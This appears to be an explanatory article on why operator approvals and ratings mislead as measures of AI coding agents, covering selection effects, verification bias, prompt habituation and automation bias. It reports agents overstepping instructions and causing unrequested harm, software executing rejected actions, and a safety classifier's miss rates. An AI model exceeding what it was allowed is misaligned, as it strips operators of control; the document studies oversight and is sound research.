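# Biases in evaluating AI agents by the verdicts of the people they assist

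## How an operator's verdict becomes a measure of an agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps such as reading files, running commands, editing code, and drafting plans and answers. Many agents work alongside a person, the operator, who sees what the agent puts forward (a proposal) and decides what to do with it. The operator's recorded response, such as an approval, a rejection or a thumbs-up, is the verdict. Verdicts cost almost nothing to collect, and companies use them both to compare agents and to train new ones.

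An operator's verdict on a proposal can differ from its correctness, which is whether the proposal was right by a standard that does not depend on the operator's response. The two can differ because operators judge only what they check, they tend to go along with what a machine shows them, and nobody sees how the work would have gone with another proposal or with no agent at all. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are heavily used and the tools keep detailed logs.

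### From proposal to log entry

Suppose a coding agent shows its operator a command that would delete a folder. The operator may check the command, meaning examine it closely enough that they could find an error, or may approve it without checking. The software logs the verdict. If the operator approves the command, the agent runs it. If the operator rejects it, the command never runs, and the agent tries something else or stops. An outcome may appear minutes or months later, when a test fails or a colleague undoes the change. Often no outcome appears, either because the proposal was right or because nobody has noticed that it was wrong.

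The log keeps only part of this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an entry for each permission decision, marked "accept" or "reject" and tagged with a source. An accept may come from an operator who clicked "Yes" or from a settings rule that let the command through without a prompt. Closing the prompt without answering counts as a reject. An optional trace adds how long the agent waited for a decision. This is about the closest the data come to showing whether anyone read the command, but a long wait could also mean the operator was away. Rejected commands never run, so they leave no result.

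Later outcomes can reveal differences between proposals that received the same verdict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. These are packaged code changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. Maintainers later reverted changes from OpenAI's Codex at about half the rate for human-written ones, and changes from another agent, Devin, at about 1.3 times the human rate. Reverts are also a partial measure, because someone has to notice a fault before the change is reverted.

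Verdicts come in several kinds. The simplest is yes or no. GitLab's *Code suggestions* documentation defines the acceptance rate as the ratio of accepted to shown suggestions. Anthropic's analytics dashboard has a similar "suggestion accept rate", next to a count of accepted lines that does not subtract lines deleted later. Operators also edit what they accept. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, analysed almost 18,000 logged coding sessions and found that 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into the operators' commits, the saved versions of a project. The rest was either rewritten by the agent or discarded or replaced by the operator. Operators give ratings less often. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of the coding agent OpenHands for one to five stars whenever the agent finished a stretch of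 work, and about 5% of interactions received a rating. With chat assistants, copying code from a reply can count as approval.

When operators don't say whether the work was good, an evaluator has to interpret their silence. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, had a language model read conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant and label what each reply implied about the work just done. Moving straight on to a new requirement counted as implicit approval, and restating the same requirement in other words counted as implicit rejection. Excluding the opening rounds, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The same assistant would therefore score 3.5% if only positive labels counted as success, and about 80% if neutral ones did too.

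Operators' verdicts are used to score agents and to train them. By mid-2025 the acceptance rate was the de facto metric for coding assistants, according to *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), an article in LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog told LeadDev that the rate was easy to instrument and that early on "any signal is better than none". In training, the verdict becomes a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning user responses into reward signals for the code editor Cursor. Bias in the verdicts misleads people who read the scores, and it also alters the agent when the verdicts are used as rewards.

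### Correctness, satisfaction and added value

The approval rate is the share of all proposals that operators approve. People who quote it may mean how often the agent is correct, how satisfied its operators are, or how much value it adds over working without it. When an agent rewrites a slow database query, the rewrite is correct if it returns the same rows faster. The operator is satisfied if the code looks clean and the explanation makes sense, even if the rewrite silently drops some rows. A rewrite that is correct and satisfies the operator still adds little value if the operator would have found the same fix in five minutes.

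*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured verdicts and performance in the same people. In the study, 243 programmers worked on coding tasks, some with no AI help and the others with autocompletion or chat from one of seven language models. A task counted as complete if the code passed private tests. Acceptance and copying of a model's output correlated with how helpful the programmers found the model, but not necessarily with how well they performed. Most participants were students and the models are now old, so the details may not apply to professionals working with current agents. The study does show that acceptance logs can reflect perceived help without reflecting actual help.

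Satisfaction also diverges from benchmark performance. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven task groups. The users could still be right, because benchmarks of this sort test an agent working alone on a well-specified task, while a person working with an agent may care about how it takes direction along the way.

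Added value is the hardest of the three to infer from a verdict, because it involves a comparison the operator never sees. METR (2026), a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that experienced open-source developers in its early-2025 experiment took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up by now, so the slowdown is dated. The finding relevant to verdicts is the gap between the effect the developers perceived and the effect METR measured.

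Speed is also an imperfect stand-in for value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported speed-up was threefold, while the gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people take on tasks that AI has made quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project. Each approval an operator gives while building that dashboard counts as much as any other.

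### The approval-rate identity

The link between approval and correctness fits in one line:

approval rate = P(correct) × P(approve given correct) + P(wrong) × P(approve given wrong)

P(correct) is the probability that a proposal is correct, and P(approve given wrong) is the probability that the operator approves a wrong proposal. Statisticians have long used this relationship for medical and other tests that misclassify some cases, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Here the operator is the imperfect test. The agent determines how often proposals are correct, but the two approval probabilities depend heavily on the operator, the pressure of the work and how plausible the agent's mistakes look. Two agents that are correct equally often can therefore receive different scores.

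In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. The operator checks 300 of them, 200 correct and 100 wrong. The operator rejects 60 of the wrong proposals it checks and mistakenly rejects 10 of the correct ones. The operator approves the other 700 proposals without checking them.

| | Correct, approved | Correct, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Total |
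|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 190 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
| Not checked | 600 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 700 |
| All | 790 | 10 | 140 | 60 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 930 out of 1,000, or 93%, which is 13 points above the true correctness of 80%. An analyst who knows that most approvals were unchecked might exclude them and use only the checked proposals. That gives 230 out of 300, or 76.7%, which is too low because the operator checked where errors seemed likely. A third of the checked proposals were wrong, compared with a seventh of the rest. The 76.7% figure is close to 80% partly by luck. An operator who made no mistakes would have approved only 200 of those 300, or 66.7%, but this operator missed 40 errors, which raised the rate.

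False approvals, meaning approvals of wrong proposals, number 140. They make up 15% of everything the operator approved, and all of them go ahead.

The operator approves 98.75% of correct proposals and 70% of wrong ones, so the identity gives 0.8 × 0.9875 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.93. If the operator instead checks all 1,000 proposals with the same skill as before, catching 60% of errors and rejecting 5% of correct proposals, the approval rate falls to 84%, though the agent has not changed. If the operator's habits stay the same and the agent improves from 80% to 90% correct, the rate rises from 93% to only 95.9%. Here, having the operator check every proposal changes the score about three times as much as halving the agent's errors.

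Real approval probabilities vary with the person and the setting. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that personal coding habits and project preferences help distinguish the suggestions developers accept from those they reject. The pattern is older than agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which a contributor's earlier dealings with a project raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. Rates also differ by type of proposal. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

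One can turn the identity round and solve for correctness, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does for automated graders:

P(correct) = (approval rate − P(approve given wrong)) ÷ (P(approve given correct) − P(approve given wrong))

With the example's numbers this is 0.23 ÷ 0.2875, which gives back 80%. But a verdict log contains neither approval probability, and estimating them requires a set of proposals whose correctness someone has independently established. The small denominator also magnifies errors in these estimates. An analyst who put P(approve given wrong) at 65% instead of 70% would calculate a correctness of 83%, and one who put it at 75% would calculate 76%. If operators approved right and wrong proposals equally often, the denominator would be zero and the approval rate would carry no information about correctness.

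### Confounding, potential outcomes and propensity

Confounding occurs when another factor influences both the thing under study and the result, so that a simple comparison mixes their effects. In a case reported by Baumann and colleagues, 65.0% of the agent's code survived into commits in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, compared with 55.9% in sessions where human and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say the difference is hard to interpret causally, because the agent may have done what people wanted more often in the vibe-coding sessions, or people may have checked its work less closely. The same problem arises when a company gives one agent to its most careful engineers and another to everyone else, then compares approval rates.

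A potential outcome is what would happen to a given case under a given course of action. Each proposal has one potential outcome if the operator approves it and another if the operator rejects it, and the task behind it has a third if there is no agent. Only one of these occurs. The others are counterfactual, and logging cannot recover them. In the example, the operator rejected 70 proposals, 60 of them wrong and 10 correct. None of the 70 ran, so a log of results cannot show which rejections prevented damage and which discarded good work.

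Propensity is the probability that an operator checks or rates a proposal, given the recorded facts about it, such as the type of file or the size of the change. The operator in the example checks 30% of proposals overall, but 25% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. An analyst can't compute the last two figures from the log, because it doesn't record which proposals were correct. How much anyone can correct for the difference afterwards depends on whether the recorded facts explain it or the operator acted on an unrecorded hunch.

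### Why use verdicts at all

Verdicts come from real tasks and from the people who wanted those tasks done. The alternatives have faults too. Automated tests can score an agent cheaply and consistently, but they can pass work that people would reject. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes to real software issues. Project maintainers would have declined to merge half of the solutions that passed. Maintainers have to keep working with the code after they merge it, so they may reject a solution for problems the test's writer didn't think to specify.

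*The Verification Horizon* makes the strongest version of this case, calling users "the most faithful verifiers". The Qwen Team argues that people often cannot state all their expectations for a task until a result violates one, so no test or written rubric fully captures their intent. This seems right for some qualities. No outside judge is better placed than the operator to know whether they wanted a shorter answer or a different library.

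An operator is an authority on what they wanted, but may have no idea whether the code is safe. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner over changes that operators had committed and found that vibe-coded work introduced roughly 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code people wrote themselves. The Qwen Team makes some allowance for mistaken judgments by labeling the user's verdict separately from whether it was fair, so a rejection can be marked unfair when the work followed the instructions correctly.

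Even so, verdicts contain information about correctness. When the Qwen Team trained a model to favour behaviour its engineers had approved and avoid what they had rejected, the model solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of the benchmark, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training that ignored the verdicts. Tests grade that benchmark, so pleasing users can't explain the gain. The verdicts came from senior engineers judging technical work in their own field, which is close to the best case for informative verdicts.

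## Which proposals get checked, rated and followed up

A proposal can drop out of the evidence at four points. The software may never show it to the operator. The operator may approve it without checking it, or may not report how it turned out. If the operator rejects it, it normally never runs, so its outcome stays unknown. Different people and programs make these choices, so the proposals with both an informed verdict and a known outcome are rarely a fair sample of what the agent produced.

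### Shown or suppressed

People can only judge the suggestions they see, and the toolmaker partly decides which ones those are. Some code editors hide autocompletions that the developer would probably reject, because unwanted suggestions break concentration. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* describes a new filter of this kind, built from a six-month log of about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers on 12 projects at one large technology company. Its designers trained it on the first 80% of the log and tested it on the rest. Developers had accepted 86% of the test suggestions that the filter predicted they would accept. The published error rates imply that they had accepted only about 10% of all the test suggestions. Switching the filter on would therefore have raised the acceptance rate from roughly 10% to 86% without any change to the model that writes the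 code. The filter would also have hidden about 14% of the suggestions that developers did accept, and these would be missing from the new log.

The filter predicts whether developers will accept a suggestion, which may have little to do with whether it is correct. The most useful predictor was the editor's version. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions, which the company attributed to the model being trained on older code and performing worse as the editor and its libraries changed. The second most useful was the share of suggestions the same developer had accepted over the previous week. Removing it lowered the filter's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Accepted and rejected suggestions barely differed in length or in similarity to the code above them.

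A developer could have a high acceptance ratio because the tool suits their work or because they press Tab without reading. The two cases can't be told apart from the log, and none of the recorded features measures whether the code was right. A filter that relies on past acceptance will also tend to keep showing suggestions to developers who usually accept them and withhold them from those who don't, so the next log will over-represent developers who usually accept. These results concern autocompletion at one company, and the predictors may not apply to agents that propose whole changes.

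Operators also decide which actions they are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. In August 2026 the company began moving most individual and team plans to an "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the operator. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

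The two arrangements shift the approval rate in opposite directions. A rule that automatically approves routine commands removes proposals that nearly everyone would approve, so the rate among the remaining prompts falls. (It rises if the analyst counts the automatic approvals as verdicts.) A classifier that blocks dangerous commands raises the rate because it removes proposals that an attentive operator would reject. A comparison of approval rates before and after the switch to auto mode therefore measures these effects along with any change in the agent.

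### Checked or waved through

Operators decide how closely to check each proposal they see. Approving proposals without checking them raises the approval rate, because the faulty ones also count as approvals.

Operators check agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis in which new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced operators give explicit verdicts mostly when there is a problem,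 so the same agent will look worse in their logs than in those of beginners, who give a verdict on every step. Complex tasks also got less oversight. Among users of Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

None of this shows how closely people read the code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked 116 people in Bangladesh who regularly use AI coding assistants at work, about three quarters of them software engineers, how they check generated code. 25.0% said they read every line before running it, 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it at once. The most common way to validate code was to run it and look at the output (73.3%), while 26.7% used unit tests. Almost all of them (99.1%) had at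 some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

That last figure counts anyone to whom this had happened even once, so it gives no rate of false approval, and people could not report bugs they never found. The figures on reading are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. Respondents who said they read carefully also reported fewer accepted bugs (a rank correlation of −0.53), but the same person supplied both answers, and Latif and colleagues note that general conscientiousness could explain part of the link. They recruited through their own professional networks and Facebook groups for software engineers in one country, which leaves out people who tried the tools and gave up.

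In the survey, about half of respondents with eight or more years of programming experience read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with up to seven years. The more experienced group had only 41 people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. If a similar difference holds elsewhere, experience is one of the confounders to look for when comparing two agents' approval rates.

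Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own tools. Some read every generated file before running anything, while others left the code unread and judged almost entirely by the page on the screen. Approval didn't always mean the developer believed the code was right. One junior developer accepted output they doubted because discarding it would have wasted the tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for usage, already spent on it. They planned to fix any bugs later.

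### Rated or met with silence

Ratings are also optional, and most operators don't give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. Those developers exchanged about 36,000 turns with the assistant and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of them (0.6%).

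Silence is hard to interpret because a satisfied person may just keep working. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed one of the assistant's replies. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, probably because a developer has to correct a poor answer but doesn't need to reply to a good one. The model matched human labels in 75% of a hand-checked sample and did better on negative messages than on positive ones, but a seven-to-one gap is too large for its errors to explain.

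*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of 42,857 thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude in October 2024 were positive, as were 73.4% of the same number in November. The two results don't contradict each other, because the users and products differ and clicking a button is not the same act as typing a complaint. Together, they show that an analyst can't assume the direction of the bias, for example that feedback comes mostly from dissatisfied people.

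Some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. For thumbs ratings,

odds that a user is satisfied = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (rating rate of dissatisfied users ÷ rating rate of satisfied users)

Suppose users give three thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, 75% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to rate, 90% are satisfied. If satisfied users are three times as likely to rate, 50% are satisfied. Researchers have built models of users who don't rate to estimate how likely one group is to rate relative to the other, but these models need information beyond the ratings, which are the same in all three cases.

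Groups of people also differ in how much feedback they give. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge whether each had succeeded. The strictest measure required hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed work or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had a slightly higher success rate than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that this may reflect skill at directing others, but that managers may also be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. Anthropic could not tell whether people later used the code or threw it away.

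Unhappy operators may also stop using the agent. In the Google data, developers who wrote more negative messages in the first four weeks were less likely to return in the next four, though the correlation was weak (0.15) and people abandon tools for many reasons. If dissatisfied people do leave, the average rating rises even when the agent hasn't improved.

### Carried out or blocked

Rejected proposals don't normally run, so evidence from later outcomes comes from approved ones. If operators are more likely to reject wrong proposals than correct ones, the approved proposals will be correct more often than the agent's proposals overall. In the earlier example, an evaluator who followed up every approved proposal with perfect accuracy would report that the agent was correct 85% of the time instead of 80%, crediting it with some of the operator's judgment.

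Agent software sometimes doesn't do what the operator decided. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether such software carries out approved actions and blocks rejected ones. Seven of 300 approvals never led to a completed action. Four public workflows for n8n, an automation tool, carried out a protected action after the person had chosen "Reject". Because the audit was designed to find faults, it doesn't establish how common they are, but it does show that an analyst should check the execution record before treating a rejection as proof that nothing happened. Otherwise, damage from a rejected action may be recorded as the operator's mistake or left out of the follow-up.

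### Selective labels

Bail decisions raise the same difficulty. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial. The court finds out whether a released defendant comes back for their hearing, but nobody learns whether it would have been safe to release a detained one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to define selectively labelled data, in which human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge picked them for seeming less risky.

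Comparing released and detained defendants with similar files doesn't fully solve this, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses differences between lenient and strict decision-makers to avoid part of the problem.

With selective labels, evaluators can see some mistakes but not others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. When the program would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower had repaid, and so test whether refusing would have been better. When the program would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record, so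 the company had no data on whether approving would have been better.

A company that tests an automatic approver on its operators' old verdicts is in the same position. It can investigate the commands that operators approved and the new system would have blocked, but it has no results to look up for commands that operators rejected and the system would have allowed. If the company scores the system by how often it agrees with the operators, each of those rejected commands counts as an error, even when the operator was wrong to reject it.

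With agents, approving a proposal doesn't guarantee that anyone will observe its outcome either. A court learns on a set date whether a released defendant appears, but there is no set date for learning whether an approved code change works. One participant in the survey by Latif and colleagues described an AI-written fix that silently disabled input validation, the step that screens what users type into a program. A demonstration can miss this kind of fault if everyone types sensible things, and the fault may stay hidden for months until someone types something the program should have rejected. An evaluator who assumes approved changes are correct unless someone complains will count such a fix as a success.

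Evaluators of agents have one advantage over courts because they can sometimes run a rejected code change in a copy of the project and see what it does. This won't work for an email to a customer or anything else whose effect depends on how the outside world responds.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers had dealt with a similar problem for decades. When doctors evaluate a screening test, they compare its results with a definitive examination such as a biopsy. But biopsies are unpleasant, so mainly patients who screen positive have them. The resulting distortion is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

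Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases of disease, which suggests a sensitivity (the share of sick patients with an abnormal result) of 91%. Of the 60 healthy patients who had a biopsy, 35 had a normal scan, which suggests a specificity of 58%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had biopsies, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. The correction assumes that, within each of these two groups, the disease was as common in all patients as in those who had biopsies. The disease was found in 50 of the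 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans and 5 of the 40 with normal scans, so the estimates are about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught an estimated 67 of 117 cases, which lowers its sensitivity from 91% to 57%, and the same correction raises its specificity from 58% to 91%.

The example applies to agents if the patients are proposals, disease is an error and an abnormal scan is the operator's rejection. The operator approves 400 of 500 proposals, or 80%, and a reviewer later re-examines most of the rejections but only a tenth of the approvals. The operator seems to approve 9% of wrong proposals and 58% of correct ones if only the re-examined proposals are counted. With those rates, the formula that estimates the share of correct proposals from the approval rate gives 144%, which is impossible. The corrected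 rates, 43% and 91%, give 77%.

An analyst who gets an impossible answer can tell that something is wrong. Less extreme differences in follow-up produce believable errors, which medical researchers have often missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and a later review of 112 studies in major journals that found the bias in 54%.

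The correction by Begg and Greenes assumes that only the test result influenced who had the definitive examination. Inverse propensity weighting lets selection depend on other recorded facts too. Neither works properly if a reviewer reopens approved proposals because something about them looked odd and the log doesn't record what. The reopened approvals would have a higher error rate than the rest, so using them to estimate errors across all approvals would make the operator seem worse than they are.

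Even when the assumption holds, small numbers make the corrected estimates unstable. In the cancer example, if the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cases of disease, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one case it would be 87%. Each of these biopsied patients represents ten patients with normal scans, so one result moves the estimate by ten percentage points. A company that re-examines a few dozen approved proposals and finds one or two errors should expect its estimates to be about as unstable.

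A different distortion appears when researchers follow up everyone, but by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive examination, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the investigators relied on finding no evidence of an embolism during later follow-up. Using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones tends to inflate estimates of a test's sensitivity and specificity. Software teams do much the same when they examine rejected changes line by line but assume that an approved change was correct unless somebody reverts it. This makes both the agent and the operator who approved its work look better than they are.

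## Why operators approve wrong proposals

In the invented example, the operator approved 140 wrong proposals, 100 without checking and 40 after checking. The 100 were failures of attention, since checking would have exposed some of the errors, while the other 40 were errors the operator wasn't able to recognise. Fewer prompts or a better reason to care may help an inattentive operator, but one who can't recognise the error needs better information or a colleague who knows more. A verdict log records both kinds of failure as plain approvals, so researchers have studied the causes mostly by planting errors and counting the people who catch them.

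### Habituation to prompts

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Permission prompts are likely to cause it because an operator may see dozens in a session, nearly all of them harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on how well people read these prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

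The testers caught the command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Early in a session they caught about 17%, and after 50 or more prompts about 5%. Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic wanted to use in place of the operator, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it let through. Both missed 110.

The decline over a session fits habituation, but habituation within the session can't be the main reason testers missed the planted command, because about 83% missed it even early on. They may have brought the habit from other work. The prompts may not have caused the decline, either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

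Working operators could be more or less careful than these testers. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so a destructive command would not have harmed them, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic reports no comparison group that was told to examine every command, so the experiment can't show how many testers would have recognised the danger if they had read the commands. The announcement calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

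Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial reason to favour a result in which manual review did badly. Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but asked for more independent confirmation of the company's other main claim, that auto mode protects against prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads). The experiment also compared auto mode with typical reviewers. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. At that time, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

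Evidence from real projects shows that operators let damaging commands through on their own systems. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These figures don't measure how often operators catch harmful commands, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

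Anthropic also infers from the 97% approval rate for permission prompts that many users click through by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish that. Suppose one prompt in 100 proposes something harmful and operators approve all the harmless ones. An operator who catches every harmful command approves 99.0% of prompts, and one who catches only 13.6% of harmful commands, like the testers, approves 99.9%. In practice, nobody could tell these operators apart by their approval rates. Anthropic's earlier article reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code. The later 97% could mean that users had become less careful, or that the agent was proposing fewer things worth refusing.

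Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything put in front of them. But an attentive operator wouldn't necessarily refuse the same share of commands, because plans leave more room for differences of taste and rejecting one may only mean asking for a change. The planted command is much better evidence of inattention than either percentage, because its correct verdict was known in advance.

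### When errors are rare

When wrong proposals are rare, even an attentive operator can miss a larger share of them. Suppose an operator becomes suspicious of 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of correct ones, the same rates at which the operator in the earlier example rejected them when checking. If one proposal in five is wrong, three quarters of the suspicions are justified, but if one in a hundred is wrong, only about one in nine is. After a run of false alarms, the operator will reasonably want stronger evidence before rejecting anything, and will therefore approve some wrong proposals they would otherwise have rejected.

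People who read medical scans and airport baggage X-rays miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those cells on average. A majority vote among seven students did slightly worse than one student. Voting helps when people make different mistakes and are right more often than not, but rarity pushed all the students towards answering "healthy". If an agent's proposals are rarely wrong, adding a second and third approver could fail for the same reason.

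Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Participants judged whether each image showed cancerous cells, answering either with yes or no or with a probability. In all four groups, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. A third of the images people saw came from a separate set with known answers, and people learned immediately whether they had judged those correctly. This feedback set was 20% cancerous for some groups and 50% for the others.

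When 20% of the cells in the feedback set were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When 50% were, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although cancerous cells were equally rare among the images that needed labels in both cases. Asking for probabilities also helped. After the researchers averaged nine people's estimates and adjusted them using the images with known answers, the miss rate in the 20% group fell to about 9% and the false alarm rate to about 3%.

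The participants' eyesight and training hadn't changed, so the bias lay largely in how much evidence they wanted before answering yes. This kind of bias responds to feedback and isn't strictly inattention or inability. Seeding known errors among real proposals might help operators as the balanced feedback set helped these participants, though the exact numbers from cell images can't be assumed to hold for shell commands.

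If operators behave this way, they will review a better agent more leniently and approve a larger share of its wrong proposals. Comparing agents by approval rate will then exaggerate how much better that agent is than a mediocre one.

### The effort a rejection costs

Approving a proposal usually takes one keystroke, while rejecting it may mean explaining why or doing the work oneself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so one rejection can bring another prompt. The study also warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving.

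In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort directly. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a crowdwork site and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures by hand to control every error.

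The experiment had a factorial design, meaning that it varied several things in every combination. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they called a suggestion wrong, while the rest only had to flag it. Half saw three correct suggestions first, and half saw three wrong ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

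Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. According to the paper's abstract, the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. Yet these participants were slightly more accurate overall (68% versus 66%), though accuracy didn't differ between the groups in a regression that controlled for age, sex, attitudes and other factors.

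Both results can be true because the extra work discouraged both correct and mistaken rejections. Participants approved more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones, and in this mix of tables the two effects roughly cancelled out. Making rejection more laborious therefore raises the approval rate even if the agent is the same and its operators judge equally well overall. It also lets more errors through, which is especially harmful when a false approval does more damage than a needless rejection.

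Reluctance to take on the work of correcting a suggestion is closer to inattention than to inability, since the participant could have caught the error. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that people don't create work for themselves by rejecting one. When operators review an agent's proposals, the nearest equivalent is a reject button that doesn't require an explanation.

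### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of examining the case oneself. Anchoring can affect people who do examine the case, because they start from the suggested answer and adjust too little. An approved error does not by itself demonstrate either bias, since the operator might have made the same mistake without the suggestion. Showing that the suggestion caused the error requires comparing operators with people who never saw it, and Beck and colleagues had no such group.

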